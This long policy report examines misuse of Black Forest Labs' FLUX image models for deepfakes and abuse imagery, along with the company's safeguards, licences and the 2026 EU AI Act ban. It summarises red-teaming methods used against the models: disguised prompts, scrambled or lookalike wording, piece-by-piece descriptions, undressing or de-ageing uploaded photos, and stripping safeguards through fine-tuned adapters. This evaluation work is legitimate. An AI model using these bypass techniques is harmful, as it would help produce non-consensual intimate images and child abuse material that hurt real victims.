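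Hawkins and colleagues generated no images, for ethical reasons, so they could not measure how many of the models produce nude images or how realistic the results are. The study can show only that many creators seemed to intend their models for non-consensual intimate imagery, the most serious use. Hawkins worked for Google DeepMind during the research, and Google sells a competing image generator that users cannot download. The method and counts are detailed enough for others to check, but Hawkins's employment is relevant where the paper assigns responsibility to open-weight developers.

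The number of "Celebrity" models uploaded to Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month of FLUX's release, and reached almost 2,400 in December. The researchers see the release as a turning point. The timing and the high share of deepfakes among FLUX adapters support this view. But the monthly totals combine all base models, and some of the people who made these models would have used Stable Diffusion if FLUX had not existed. FLUX probably made the problem worse because it produced better pictures and could be fine-tuned effectively at low cost, but nobody can tell from these data by how much.

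### Child sexual abuse material

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation with legal permission to view child sexual abuse material (CSAM), searches for it online and has it removed. *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that IWF analysts identified 8,029 realistic AI-generated CSAM images and videos in 2025. That was 14% more than in 2024, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026). Videos made up 3,443 of the 2025 total, compared with 13 in 2024.

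These figures do not show how much of the material came from FLUX. The Foundation blacks out model names in the offenders' messages it quotes, and it does not break down its totals by model family. Its general finding that open models are offenders' "tool of choice" is still relevant to Black Forest Labs. These models run on the offender's own computer, where no company can see or refuse a request.

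Adapters have also been misused. In December 2025, the analysts found 202 models on one dark-web forum. Offenders had trained some of them to generate images of known abuse victims. This harms those victims directly, because new images of them keep appearing years after the abuse ended.

The Foundation also found that some newer image models can imitate a person from a single picture, without an adapter. If that becomes common, adapter counts like the Oxford one will miss a growing share of the misuse. The growth in video matters for Black Forest Labs because FLUX 3 also generates video.

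### Why independent measurements are difficult

The Oxford researchers counted files, and the Internet Watch Foundation counted pictures that its analysts found. Neither count measures how often a particular FLUX model produces a prohibited picture when someone asks for one. To measure that, a tester would have to give the same set of requests to several models.

For a model with open weights, the tester would also have to repeat the test after fine-tuning. Suppose an unaltered model produced prohibited pictures in 2 of 100 attempts and a fine-tuned copy in 90. The first figure would reflect what a casual user could get but would badly understate what people can do with the downloaded model. The tester would also have to report whether any filters were switched on, because a filtered service and an unfiltered copy of the same model could give very different results.

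Black Forest Labs has commissioned its own safety tests. Outsiders can also download the open models and test them without asking the company, which is an advantage over hosted systems. But the law restricts testing for CSAM, since generating it is a crime in the UK even when no real child is involved. Testing for sexual images of real adults also raises ethical problems, because it would mean creating the images the test is supposed to help prevent.

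The British government has moved to let designated bodies such as the Internet Watch Foundation test AI models for CSAM. The Foundation wants to test models both before and after release. For open-weight models, the test before release is more important because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards.

### The dispute over responsibility

Black Forest Labs responded to WIRED that developers, platforms and authorities must work together. That is true, but it doesn't specify what each should do or who is at fault if none of them does it.

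#### The developer

Only the developer can decide what goes into the original training data and whether to publish the weights. The Internet Watch Foundation argues that developers must therefore build in child safety from the start. It also cites a survey in which 82% of British adults said the government should ensure that "uncensored" AI systems are safe by design. The survey is evidence of public support, but it can't show whether such a design would still work after fine-tuning.

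Hawkins and colleagues suggest that developers remove more sexual content from training data, use stronger filters and add watermarks that identify the base model. They concede that local fine-tuning limits all of these measures. A developer could take this as a reason not to add safeguards, since someone will eventually undo them.

Protections that are easy to add are still worth including, because many people who would misuse a model with one click will not spend an evening altering it. But if a few skilled people publish adapters that undo a safeguard, it no longer stops others, who can download the adapters. On Civitai, fewer than 3,000 accounts supplied files that other people downloaded almost 15 million times, so most users never had to train anything.

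Withholding the weights would be much more effective against misuse of a new model. But it would also prevent the furniture maker's adapter and other legitimate uses of open models, and it would leave Stable Diffusion and existing copies of FLUX in circulation. The case for withholding is therefore strongest when a new model makes the abuse considerably easier or more realistic than the models people already have.

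#### The hosting platform

The concentration of uploads in a few accounts weakens the developer's safeguards but helps hosting platforms. If a few thousand accounts supply nearly everyone else, banning the most active ones and removing their files could have a large effect. Hawkins and colleagues recommend this, along with requiring uploaders to prove that the person depicted has consented.

When the researchers examined the two sites, Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, but still hosted almost 200 of the deepfake models in the study. It seemed to act mainly after complaints. Civitai's rules focused on the pictures displayed on the site, so they could permit a model that generated nude pictures of an actress as long as the sample images showed her dressed.

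Civitai did much better with material involving children. It had banned photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no models designed to produce them. The company reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models for generating CSAM. The difference suggests that Civitai could have removed many more deepfakes of adults if it had treated them as seriously.

Social networks have a similar role in countering propaganda because they can act on false captions and coordinated accounts, which Black Forest Labs cannot see. Check First directed its main demand at X, which it accused of doing too little against Operation Overload. Bluesky had suspended 65% of the campaign accounts the researchers identified there.

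#### The company that runs the model

In the Grok case, xAI bears the most responsibility, since it saw the requests and chose not to refuse them. Hosted services can also deter offenders. On the dark-web forums that Internet Watch Foundation analysts monitor, offenders warn each other against using cloud services for CSAM because they fear the operator could identify them, and some forums ban anyone who tries.

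This protection depends on the operator, as the Grok Imagine scandal showed. It also disappears when a person downloads the weights and becomes both operator and user.

#### The user and the law

Anyone who creates a sexual image of a person without their consent is responsible for it, but the creator can be hard to identify because a picture made at home may carry no trace of who made it. Hawkins and colleagues therefore want regulators to have powers against people who create or use non-consensual models, as well as those who share the pictures.

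Lawmakers have started with AI models that generate child sexual abuse material (CSAM). In March 2026, a British bill that would make it a crime to create, possess or supply a model for this purpose was close to becoming law, and EU institutions were negotiating a similar rule. Such laws could cover an adapter trained on pictures of victims, even if nobody can prove that its owner has generated anything with it. They would be much harder to apply to the base FLUX model, which Black Forest Labs designed for general use.

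Aleph Alpha argued in 2023 that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the models alone. For FLUX, this argument works fairly well in the case of Grok, where one company controlled the use and could have added filters. It works badly for adapters, because people use them on thousands of private computers and the authorities may learn of it only when a victim finds the pictures.

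## Black Forest Labs' safeguards and the FLUX.2 safety tests

Black Forest Labs told WIRED in 2025 that it used several layers of safeguards. *Capable, Open, and Safe*, a post the company published in February 2026, explains those safeguards and compares how FLUX.2 and other companies' models respond to attempted misuse. It deals mainly with non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) and child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Since then, the company has released FLUX 3, and the EU has banned AI systems that generate either kind of material without adequate safeguards.

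### The four stages

The company first filters its training data. It removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures, as well as known CSAM, which it identifies with help from the Internet Watch Foundation. It joined the foundation in March 2025 and gained access to a list of more than 2.7 million hashes, or digital fingerprints of pictures, according to the foundation's *IWF and Black Forest Labs join forces to combat harmful AI-generated content* (2025). A developer can calculate a hash for every picture it has collected and delete any picture whose hash is on the list, so its staff don't have to look at the material.

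Hash matching finds only pictures that someone has already identified. It also can't stop a model from combining things it has learned separately, such as what children look like and what naked adults look like. Black Forest Labs gives this as a reason for also filtering out legal nudity. The company doesn't say how much its filters miss. If a filter caught 99% of 10 million nude pictures, 100,000 would remain in the training data.

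In the second stage, post-training, the company fine-tunes the model several times to suppress certain concepts. It does this for both text-to-image generation, where the user only types a description, and image-to-image generation, where the user also uploads a picture for the model to change. Image-to-image generation is more dangerous for people who aren't famous, because their faces don't need to be in the training data.

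At the third stage, deployment, the safeguards depend on who runs the model. On its own servers, Black Forest Labs filters sexual content, hate, violence and depictions of self-harm. It also attaches provenance metadata to images and submits reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. People who download a model get filter software and a link to tools for adding the metadata. The company says the licences for its most capable open models require users to apply filters, but someone running a model on their own computer can leave the filters out.

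After releasing a model, Black Forest Labs watches for misuse on its own services and among outside developers. It sends takedown requests to websites and businesses that misuse its models, and it can ban users. Oxford researchers counted more than 1,200 FLUX models depicting real people. The company gives no figures for takedowns or bans, so outsiders can't tell how many of these models it has tried to remove.

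### Promises to the public and terms for customers

Black Forest Labs commits to less in its formal documents than it describes in its February post. In the version of its *Responsible AI Development Policy* that was online in January 2026, the company wrote, "When law requires, we moderate unlawful content across our API". Taken literally, this commits it to filtering only unlawful content, and only where the law requires it. The February post mentions no such condition.

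The two statements don't necessarily conflict. The company may filter more than it has promised to, or it may have changed its practice between January and February. But any filtering beyond its promise is voluntary. If filtering became expensive or annoyed paying customers, Black Forest Labs could reduce it to the legal minimum without breaking the commitment it made in January.

The contract for business customers in the EU also gives the company wide discretion. Under Black Forest Labs' *EU Developer Terms of Service* (2026), revised on 26 August, the company has "no obligation" to screen requests or pictures in advance but reserves the right to do so. Customers give up claims arising from "the failure to implement adequate content filtering or content moderation". They must also have documented consent from every identifiable person in the material they upload, and cover the company's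 costs if someone sues over their use of the service.

The contract gives a business that builds an app on FLUX little basis for demanding good filters from Black Forest Labs, even though the app's users may depend on them. Such terms are common in software contracts, and no provider can guarantee that a filter will catch everything. The waiver also binds only the customer, so if a stranger uploads a woman's photograph, it can't take away any claim she has against the company.

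The rules for users are much stricter. Black Forest Labs' *Usage Policy* (2026), revised on 4 August, prohibits NCII, CSAM and sexual or misleading depictions of real people without their documented consent. It also prohibits political campaigning, content likely to mislead voters and the removal of provenance marks. These rules also apply to modified versions of the models. They would have covered the fake ballot pictures from Grok and the fake riot pictures in the pro-Russian campaign.

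Some of the rules are so broad that many harmless users probably break them. For example, the developer terms forbid uploading pictures of anyone under 18, so an app that brightens family holiday photos would routinely violate them. A broad rule makes it easier to close an abusive account, but it doesn't show that anyone checks what people upload.

### Red-teaming by ActiveFence and Cinder

Black Forest Labs has hired at least two outside companies, including ActiveFence, to attack its models before release. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* describes how ActiveFence's experts wrote hundreds of prompts by hand to get around the safeguards. Before safety training, early versions of FLUX produced sexually explicit pictures, deepfakes and non-consensual intimate imagery. Black Forest Labs used the findings to retrain the models.

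ActiveFence found critical risks in every round of testing, which suggests that its experts searched thoroughly. But its account, which also advertises its services, gives no failure rates from before or after the retraining and doesn't identify the versions tested. The account is reasonable evidence that the testing took place and influenced the training, but not of how safe the released models were.

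The second company, Cinder, tested all five open-weight models in the FLUX.2 family. The largest, FLUX.2 dev, has 32 billion parameters. The other four belong to the klein series, which comes in two sizes, 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, each with a base version and a faster version. Black Forest Labs designed klein to run on users' own computers and to make more realistic photographs.

#### How Cinder tested the models

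Cinder used about 3,800 prompts, some with text alone and others with uploaded pictures. Some prompts asked directly for prohibited content. Others hid the request in a harmless context, scrambled the spelling, replaced a forbidden word with something that looks similar, or described a picture piece by piece so that each part was acceptable but the whole was not.

The testers uploaded pictures and asked the models to undress someone, make a person look younger, or merge several people or pictures into a prohibited scene. These are realistic attacks. "Nudifier" apps, for example, offer to undress people in photos.

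Human reviewers judged the results. To decide whether a picture was potential NCII, they considered whether it showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable. For potential CSAM, they considered apparent age, nudity anywhere in the picture, and sexual or abusive features. They also noted how a model avoided a prohibited result, for instance by ignoring the prompt or cropping the picture. These notes helped Black Forest Labs adjust its training.

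Cinder ran the same tests on early, intermediate and final versions of FLUX.2, and on popular open-weight models from other companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

#### What Black Forest Labs reported

Black Forest Labs says the five FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other companies' models. Post-training had reduced vulnerabilities by 77% to 98% compared with earlier versions of the same models. The klein models did best, which matters because the company expects people to run them at home more than the others. Further tests suggested that standard moderation by the model's operator could eliminate nearly all the remaining failures.

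This is much more informative than the ActiveFence account or anything Aleph Alpha has published about attacks on its models. Black Forest Labs describes the attacks and how people labelled the results, and it acknowledges an important gap in the tests. It also reports each model's general quality rating next to its failure rate. Without the quality ratings, a reader might suspect that FLUX.2 produced fewer prohibited images only because it generates worse images.

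In an article by CISPA, a German research centre for information security, the computer scientist Cretu criticises companies for publicly supporting child-safety recommendations without disclosing which measures they have taken or how well these work. Black Forest Labs discloses its measures but reports their effect only in relative terms.

### How much the Cinder results prove

Black Forest Labs commissioned the study, chose what to publish and had a commercial interest in a good result. The figures may still be accurate, and few others would have paid for such work. But the company didn't publish the prompts or the number of failures, so nobody else can check the calculation.

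The published chart shows each model's failure rate relative to that of the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0. A model with a tenth of Hunyuan's failure rate would therefore look the same on the chart whether the two models failed on 6% and 60% of prompts or on 1% and 10%.

The company's range for the reduction from earlier versions has a similar problem, because its two ends describe very different models. If an early version failed on 40 of 100 prompts, a 77% reduction would leave about nine failures, and a 98% reduction would leave about one.

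The comparison may also favour FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs saw Cinder's results during development and changed its training in response. Its competitors, whose models were given the same tests, presumably had no such opportunity. FLUX.2 may therefore be better at resisting these particular tricks than new ones. Black Forest Labs doesn't say whether Cinder used new prompts in the final round, which would have reduced this advantage.

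It is also unclear whether every model received all 3,800 prompts. If the prompts had been divided equally among ten models, each would have received 380, and a model that fails on 0.8% of prompts would pass all of them about one time in twenty. The number of prompts per model therefore matters a great deal for rare but very serious failures such as generating CSAM.

#### One attempt and fifty attempts

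A failure rate per prompt also understates what a persistent user can achieve. Suppose a model produces a prohibited picture in 3% of attempts. This is a hypothetical figure, since the real one is unpublished. The chance that one attempt fails to produce it is 97%. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all 50 fail to produce it is 0.97 multiplied by itself 50 times, or about 22%. The user therefore succeeds at least once with a probability of about 78%:

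1 − 0.97⁵⁰ ≈ 0.78

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3% | 26% | 78% | 95% |
| 0.3% | 3% | 14% | 26% |

Cutting the success rate per attempt from 30% to 3% would stop most people who try once or twice, but few of those who try 100 times. Cutting it from 3% to 0.3% would stop most of the persistent users as well. Knowing that FLUX.2 is ten times better than its competitors is therefore of limited use without knowing the actual rates.

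At nine seconds per picture, the speed NVIDIA measured for the later FLUX 3 Image Klein on a home graphics card, fifty attempts would take about seven and a half minutes. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. But users learn from their failures and copy prompts that have worked for others, which could raise the success rate above the table's figure.

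An operator that monitors its service can interrupt this process by closing an account after the third or fourth suspicious request. The company's finding that moderation removes nearly all remaining failures is therefore reassuring for hosted services, but it doesn't apply to a downloaded copy whose user has turned off the filters.

#### The missing test

Cinder didn't test whether the safeguards survive fine-tuning or LoRAs, which account for most of the documented sexual misuse of FLUX. Black Forest Labs acknowledges this, but it expects that removing its safeguards would take more skill, data and computing power than removing those of other models. It also expects Hugging Face and Civitai to keep improving their moderation of harmful add-ons.

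The first expectation is plausible, since an attacker would have to supply what the data filters kept out. But only testing can show how much harder this makes the attack. A tester could train adapters on each model with the same pictures of consenting adults and record how many pictures and hours it took before the safeguards failed. Even if FLUX.2's safeguards took an evening to break and its competitors' took ten minutes, few determined attackers would give up.

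If someone published an adapter, other users wouldn't need to make even that effort, so the second expectation, better moderation by the platforms, is at least as important. Black Forest Labs can ask a platform to remove an adapter but can't make the platform look for others.

### The marginal-risk argument

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test other companies' models to estimate the "marginal risk" of its own releases, meaning the harm a new model adds beyond what people can already do without it. If anyone can download a model that readily produces abusive pictures, a new model that resists such requests ten times better may add very little harm. It may even reduce harm if people switch to it from less resistant models.

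The company also describes itself as the only European or American developer releasing frontier open-weight models for images and video. It argues that if it stopped, developers who need such a model would probably turn to the Chinese models that did worse in Cinder's tests. A furniture shop that only wants to generate pictures of chairs would then be using a model with weaker safeguards.

Whether a release does more good than harm depends on how many people switch to the new model from older ones and how many new users it attracts. Suppose 1,000 people use an older model to make abusive pictures. If each tries ten times and 30% of attempts succeed, they produce 3,000 pictures. If half of them switch to a model on which only 3% of attempts succeed, the total falls to 1,650. But if the new model is so fast and easy to use that another 10,000 people each try ten times to make such pictures,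 they produce 3,000 more, and the total rises to 4,650.

Black Forest Labs presents its models as fast, realistic and easy to run at home, qualities that might attract new users. Stable Diffusion was already freely available when Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1, its first model, in August 2024, yet FLUX.1 still seems to have made the problem of deepfake adapters worse. Better models can therefore add considerable harm even where worse ones already exist.

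A comparison with existing models also sets no upper limit on harm. If every developer only has to be safer than the worst competitor, they can all release unsafe models. Cohere's rule of avoiding significant regressions has a similar weakness. Black Forest Labs says the Cinder tests informed its decision to release FLUX.2, but it hasn't named a failure rate that would have made it withhold a model.

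The argument would be stronger if the company had compared the models after fine-tuning. People determined to make abusive pictures will use an altered model if it works better. If FLUX.2 and its competitors are equally easy to alter, the tenfold difference disappears for those users, but FLUX.2's advantage in quality remains.

### Licences and what they can enforce

After the Cinder tests, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.2 dev and the two larger klein models under a non-commercial licence. It released the two 4-billion-parameter klein models under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that Aleph Alpha later chose for Kolibri.

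The older Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 [dev] Non-Commercial License* prohibits military use, surveillance, biometric processing and any use that breaks the law or violates other people's rights. Users may not remove the company's protections. The restrictions also apply to every modified version, and the licence ends automatically if the user breaks it. It does not require users to run a filter, so the filter requirement that the company described in February 2026 must have come later.

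Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1*, which covers the 9-billion-parameter klein model, makes the weights available for "non-commercial and non-production use". Users must also request access to FLUX.2 dev through Hugging Face, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *FLUX* entry. The index found no list of the model's training data sources.

Apache 2.0 doesn't restrict what the model may generate, so the company can't revoke a user's licence for making abusive pictures. Switching off the filters doesn't breach the licence either, although making such pictures may still be a crime.

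| | 4-billion-parameter klein models | Larger FLUX.2 models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial licence |
| Free commercial use | Yes | No |
| Restrictions on use in the licence | None | Yes |
| Duty to use filters | None | Yes, according to the company |

The introduction to Black Forest Labs' usage policy extends the policy to anyone who uses a FLUX model or an adapted version. But someone who downloads a 4B model under Apache 2.0 already has permission to use it and may never have accepted the policy, so the company would probably find it difficult to enforce the policy against them.

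A licence gives the company good grounds to demand that a business stop offering a nudifier app or that a website remove an adapter. It has almost no effect on an anonymous person at home, because someone already committing a more serious offence is unlikely to be deterred by breach of contract. With the 4B models, the company loses its leverage over businesses and websites and has to rely on the law and the platforms' own rules.

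Black Forest Labs could defend the choice by pointing to the tests, in which klein had the fewest vulnerabilities. Many companies also want a model they can use without legal uncertainty. NVIDIA's *black forest labs / flux.2-klein-4b* shows that a responsible operator may add protection voluntarily, since NVIDIA runs the model with its own Cosmos guardrail. But the main concern has always been operators who don't add protection, and Black Forest Labs has placed the fewest conditions on the models that are easiest to run without supervision.

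### FLUX 3: new abilities and fewer published tests

When Black Forest Labs announced FLUX 3 in July 2026, it promised to release each capability only after an early-access phase that would include "rigorous safety-testing". The company does not appear to have published the results of those tests, and the announcements for the next two models focus on quality, speed and price.

#### Video, sound and robot action

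FLUX 3 can generate videos of up to 20 seconds with sound, including speech in several languages. It can continue an existing clip or take a person from one video and place them in another. Black Forest Labs considers it particularly good at facial expressions. These abilities are useful both to filmmakers and to people who want to fake videos of politicians saying things they never said.

The Cinder tests covered only still images, so their results can't be assumed to apply to video. A video might start with a fully dressed person and end with a prohibited scene, which a filter that checks only the first frame would miss. The images could also be harmless while the voice imitates a real person without permission. A good test would have to cover the whole clip, including its sound.

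The company is also adapting FLUX 3 to control robots. It developed FLUX-mimic with mimic robotics, and the partners are trying it out on production tasks at Audi. The hazards are physical, such as a robot arm moving when a worker's hand is in the way. Tests for prohibited pictures don't cover such hazards, and the July announcement describes no tests that do. Factories have their own safety rules and emergency stops, so the lack of described tests doesn't mean that the robots operate without safeguards.

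On 3 August, Black Forest Labs (2026) published a summary of FLUX 3's training content, using the EU's template. The content includes captions for pictures and videos, and text derived from users' interactions with the company's services, with identifying details removed. The company gave the amount of text as between 1 billion and 10 trillion tokens. The template prescribes this range, but it is too wide to be of much use for judging the model. The summary doesn't include tests of the model's outputs.

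#### FLUX 3 Image Klein

The gap in testing matters most for FLUX 3 Image Klein, because anyone has been able to download it since 15 October. The model can combine up to ten reference pictures and edit photographs on a laptop. Black Forest Labs designed its base version for fine-tuning, and common software could train LoRAs on it from the first day. The company published the model under its FLUX Kommunity License.

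In the company's own evaluations, Klein scored 91 Elo points more than the 9-billion-parameter FLUX.2 model at generating pictures from text, with 38% fewer parameters. A lead of that size means people should prefer Klein's picture in about 63% of comparisons. These improvements affect marginal risk because they make realistic pictures available to people with cheaper computers.

The announcement compares the model's quality and speed with other companies' models in detail, but Black Forest Labs does not appear to have published a safety comparison like the one for FLUX.2. It may well have run such tests. If the results were as good as before, publishing them would have been easy and would have supported its claim that openness and safety go together.

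Alice's *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) is weak evidence that testing continued. ActiveFence renamed itself Alice in 2026. This version of its case study, dated 6 October, refers to red-teaming "across every model release". But it doesn't mention FLUX 3 in its description of the client, and it lists about 50 employees for Black Forest Labs, half the current number. The text may therefore be older than its date.

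#### FLUX 3.1 Image

Black Forest Labs released FLUX 3.1 Image on 3 December through its API, where the company can filter requests and results. It also licenses weights to companies that want to fine-tune a model and run it on their own servers. These customers have identified themselves and signed a contract, unlike people who download Klein.

One new function lets a user brush over part of a picture and describe what should replace it, while everything outside the marked area stays the same. Black Forest Labs suggests using it to change an outfit. An online shop could show a customer in a different jacket, but someone else could try to make the person appear naked, which is why filters are needed. The announcement contains no figures on how often such attempts succeed.

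### The EU ban from 2 December 2026

The day before FLUX 3.1 Image appeared, two new prohibitions in the EU AI Act took effect, as announced in the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The first covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The second covers systems that generate or alter CSAM. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

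A general image generator can fall under the ban even if nobody designed it for abuse. According to the recitals of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the ban covers providers of systems intended to produce such material, as well as providers of systems for which this is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" if they have not taken reasonable and adequate precautions. Lawyers at Orrick, in *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and at Paul, Weiss, in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, also read the ban this way.

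The ban doesn't cover images of people who aren't identifiable, unrealistic art, or pictures made with the depicted person's explicit consent, so a model that can draw naked people can still comply. Black Forest Labs goes further than the ban by removing many kinds of nudity from its training data, presumably because a model that can't draw nudity well is also less useful for abuse.

#### Precautions before release

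The recitals list cleaned training data, refusal training, filters, usage restrictions and systems for reporting abuse as possible precautions. Black Forest Labs uses nearly all of these in some form. Cleaned training data and refusal training matter most for an open-weight model because their effects are built into the weights that users download. The company also has to show that its precautions work. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material.

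The Cinder tests would help with the first condition, because a model that does ten times better than its competitors is probably close to the state of the art. They would help less with the second, because an authority would want to know how often the model fails, which the public figures don't show. Black Forest Labs could give the authority the unpublished rates for FLUX.2, but for FLUX 3 Image Klein it would need new tests.

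The word "reproducible" could also cause disputes. A picture that appears in 3% of attempts looks like an accident if someone tries once, but a user who tries 50 times will usually get it. If authorities considered only single attempts, they would miss what people can do with a copy of the model at home.

#### Fine-tuning and corrections after release

Providers must account for foreseeable ways of bypassing their precautions "without significant technical modification". This clearly includes rewording a prompt, so a developer can't blame the user for doing that. Training a new adapter on hundreds of pictures is probably a significant modification. Loading an adapter that someone else has published is harder to classify, because it changes the model substantially but takes the user only a few clicks. Much of the documented misuse of FLUX involves adapters loaded this way.

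Campaigners had asked for some protection for open developers. In April 2026, before the final text, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* argued that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable for misuse by others or for "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The final text gives providers less protection over jailbreaks than AlgorithmWatch wanted, since they are expected to prevent foreseeable ones, but it doesn't make them responsible for everything people do to a model afterwards.

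When a provider learns that people have bypassed its precautions, it must take corrective measures that are reasonable for the way it released the system. The recitals mention open-source release as a factor. For Black Forest Labs, that could mean publishing a corrected version, withdrawing the old one and asking platforms to remove harmful adapters. On its API, where it keeps control, authorities can expect filters and monitoring.

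The company promises to moderate its API "when law requires". Because of the ban, EU law now effectively requires moderation of NCII and CSAM. The ban creates no such duty for hate or violence, so the promise remains as weak as before for that content.

The company had already changed its usage policy on 4 August, eleven days after the EU published the regulation. Under the policy, users in the EU may not build the company's services into a system that generates CSAM or non-consensual intimate material, and the description of consent closely follows the law. The regulation's recitals accept usage restrictions as one possible precaution, but such a clause would hardly be adequate by itself if abusers ignored it.

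#### Open questions

Authorities must still decide how the ban applies to weights alone, because it covers AI systems and the Act treats a model as only one component of a system. FLUX 3 Image Klein comes with code for running it and a demonstration interface, so an authority could reasonably treat the whole package as a system. It is less clear whether a file of weights alone would count as one. The Act's exemption for free and open-source systems does not extend to prohibited practices.

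The new rules could reduce the legal risk of testing models for CSAM. Under the regulation's recitals, the ban should not prevent red-teaming to check compliance if national law recognises a "without right" defence, which protects people who handle such material for a legitimate purpose. A tester in Germany would still have to check that German criminal law allows the work.

National authorities and the EU's AI Office enforce the ban, and victims can complain to them or go to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudifier apps on their services. It started with distributors of such apps rather than developers of the underlying models. Its draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027,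 so Black Forest Labs can ask whether a ready-made adapter counts as a significant modification.

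## The European codes that German developers have signed

Black Forest Labs must comply with the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images. Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha have also signed two codes of practice, which set out ways to meet other duties under the AI Act. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, covers the models. The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, from June 2026, covers how companies mark what their models produce.

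### The three chapters of the General-Purpose AI Code

Under the Transparency chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer documents a model before putting it on the EU market, updates the documentation when the model changes, and keeps old versions until ten years after release. The developer also publishes a contact address and normally has 14 days to answer questions from companies that build on the model. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can demand the documentation.

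Models under free and open-source licences are exempt from this chapter unless they pose systemic risk. Kolibri and the smaller FLUX.2 klein models probably qualify because of their Apache 2.0 licence. Pharia probably doesn't, because its public licence is non-commercial. The exemption is defensible because outsiders can learn a lot about an open model by examining it. But it also means that the two companies have to document their open-source models the least, even though they have kept the least control over them.

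The Copyright chapter requires developers to write a copyright policy and assign clear responsibility for it within the company. When a developer collects training data from the web, it may not get around paywalls, and it must skip sites that European authorities have identified as persistent copyright violators. It must also obey robots.txt, a file that lists which pages of a website automated visitors may not copy. The developer has to reduce the chance that its model reproduces protected works, prohibit infringing uses, and deal with complaints from rights holders. For Black Forest Labs, this could mean preventing FLUX from drawing a near-copy of a film studio's cartoon character. Open-source models are not exempt from this chapter.

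The Safety and Security chapter is much more demanding. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a developer works through these steps:

1. It writes a safety framework that specifies when it will test a model and who is responsible, and gives the AI Office an uncensored copy.
2. It lists the large-scale risks the model could pose and describes how each could lead to harm.
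3. It tests the model, for example through adversarial attacks or studies of how much it helps people with a dangerous task, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with measurable risk tiers, leaving a safety margin for anything the tests may have missed.
5. If the risk is unacceptable, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment, or it does not proceed.
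6. It sends the AI Office a report on the model before release.

After release, the developer monitors the model, gives independent evaluators free access and reports serious incidents. It has two days to report an incident that affects critical infrastructure. This chapter is the only part of either code that requires a safety framework with both thresholds and a halting rule.

The code's safety and security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models, because it is a means of showing compliance with safety duties that Article 55 of the Act imposes on them alone. Aleph Alpha's models so far are very probably not systemic-risk models, but it is uncertain whether the full FLUX 3 model is one.

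### When the two companies signed

Aleph Alpha announced its commitment to the EU's code of practice on 29 July 2025, according to MLex's *Aleph Alpha signs EU’s code of practice for AI models* (2025). Kroet reports in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* that it was among the first 26 signatories. Black Forest Labs had signed by 17 April 2026, when it appeared on the European Commission's list, which doesn't date individual signatures.

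Aleph Alpha appears to have signed all three chapters of the code, but the evidence is mixed. The European Commission lists both Aleph Alpha and Black Forest Labs without restriction, and mentions xAI separately because it signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Shortly before the announcement, however, Bertuzzi reported that Aleph Alpha would endorse the parts on transparency and copyright. Bertuzzi may have described an earlier plan, or only the chapters that would affect the company immediately.

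The difference has no practical effect for the models Aleph Alpha has released. It could matter after the takeover by Cohere, which is also on the list without restriction. If the combined company trained a systemic-risk model, the code would require measurable risk tiers, which Cohere rejects for catastrophic capabilities in its present framework. Cohere would then have to rewrite its framework or show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

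Eight of the 28 organisations listed as signatories in April, none of them a well-known AI developer, were missing from the list by September, and the Commission gave no reason. Both German companies were still listed.

### What a developer has to document

The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form* lists the information that developers document under the Transparency chapter. Developers can use the form or record the same information another way. Each entry specifies whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model.

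Pharia is a useful example because Aleph Alpha has already published much of the information. Since the model came out before August 2025, the company has until 2 August 2027 to bring it into line with the Act. The entries might look like this:

| Subject | Possible entry for Pharia | Who can receive it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parameters | 7.04 billion | AI Office; the others get a range, here 5 to 15 billion |
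| Computing power for training | 4.4 × 10²³ operations | AI Office; national authorities get the order of magnitude |
| How the developer cleaned the data | Filters for language, length and repetition | All three |
| Measures against unsuitable data sources | Exclusion of 4.58 million websites | AI Office and national authorities |
| Measures against bias in the data | Any that Aleph Alpha took | AI Office and national authorities |
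| Hardware needed to run the model | Suitable types of chip | Downstream providers |

The form would also require more detail than the model card on some points. The European Open Source AI Index notes that the card describes some of the data for Pharia's instruction training only as self-created or "procured proprietary datasets". On the form, Aleph Alpha would have to explain how it obtained the rights to third-party data, unless it had already disclosed this in its public summary of the training data.

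The entry on unsuitable data sources is especially important for an image model. In it, the developer describes any methods it used to detect child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate imagery, among other things. A developer that used none could truthfully say so. The developer is not asked to report how many such pictures its filters missed.

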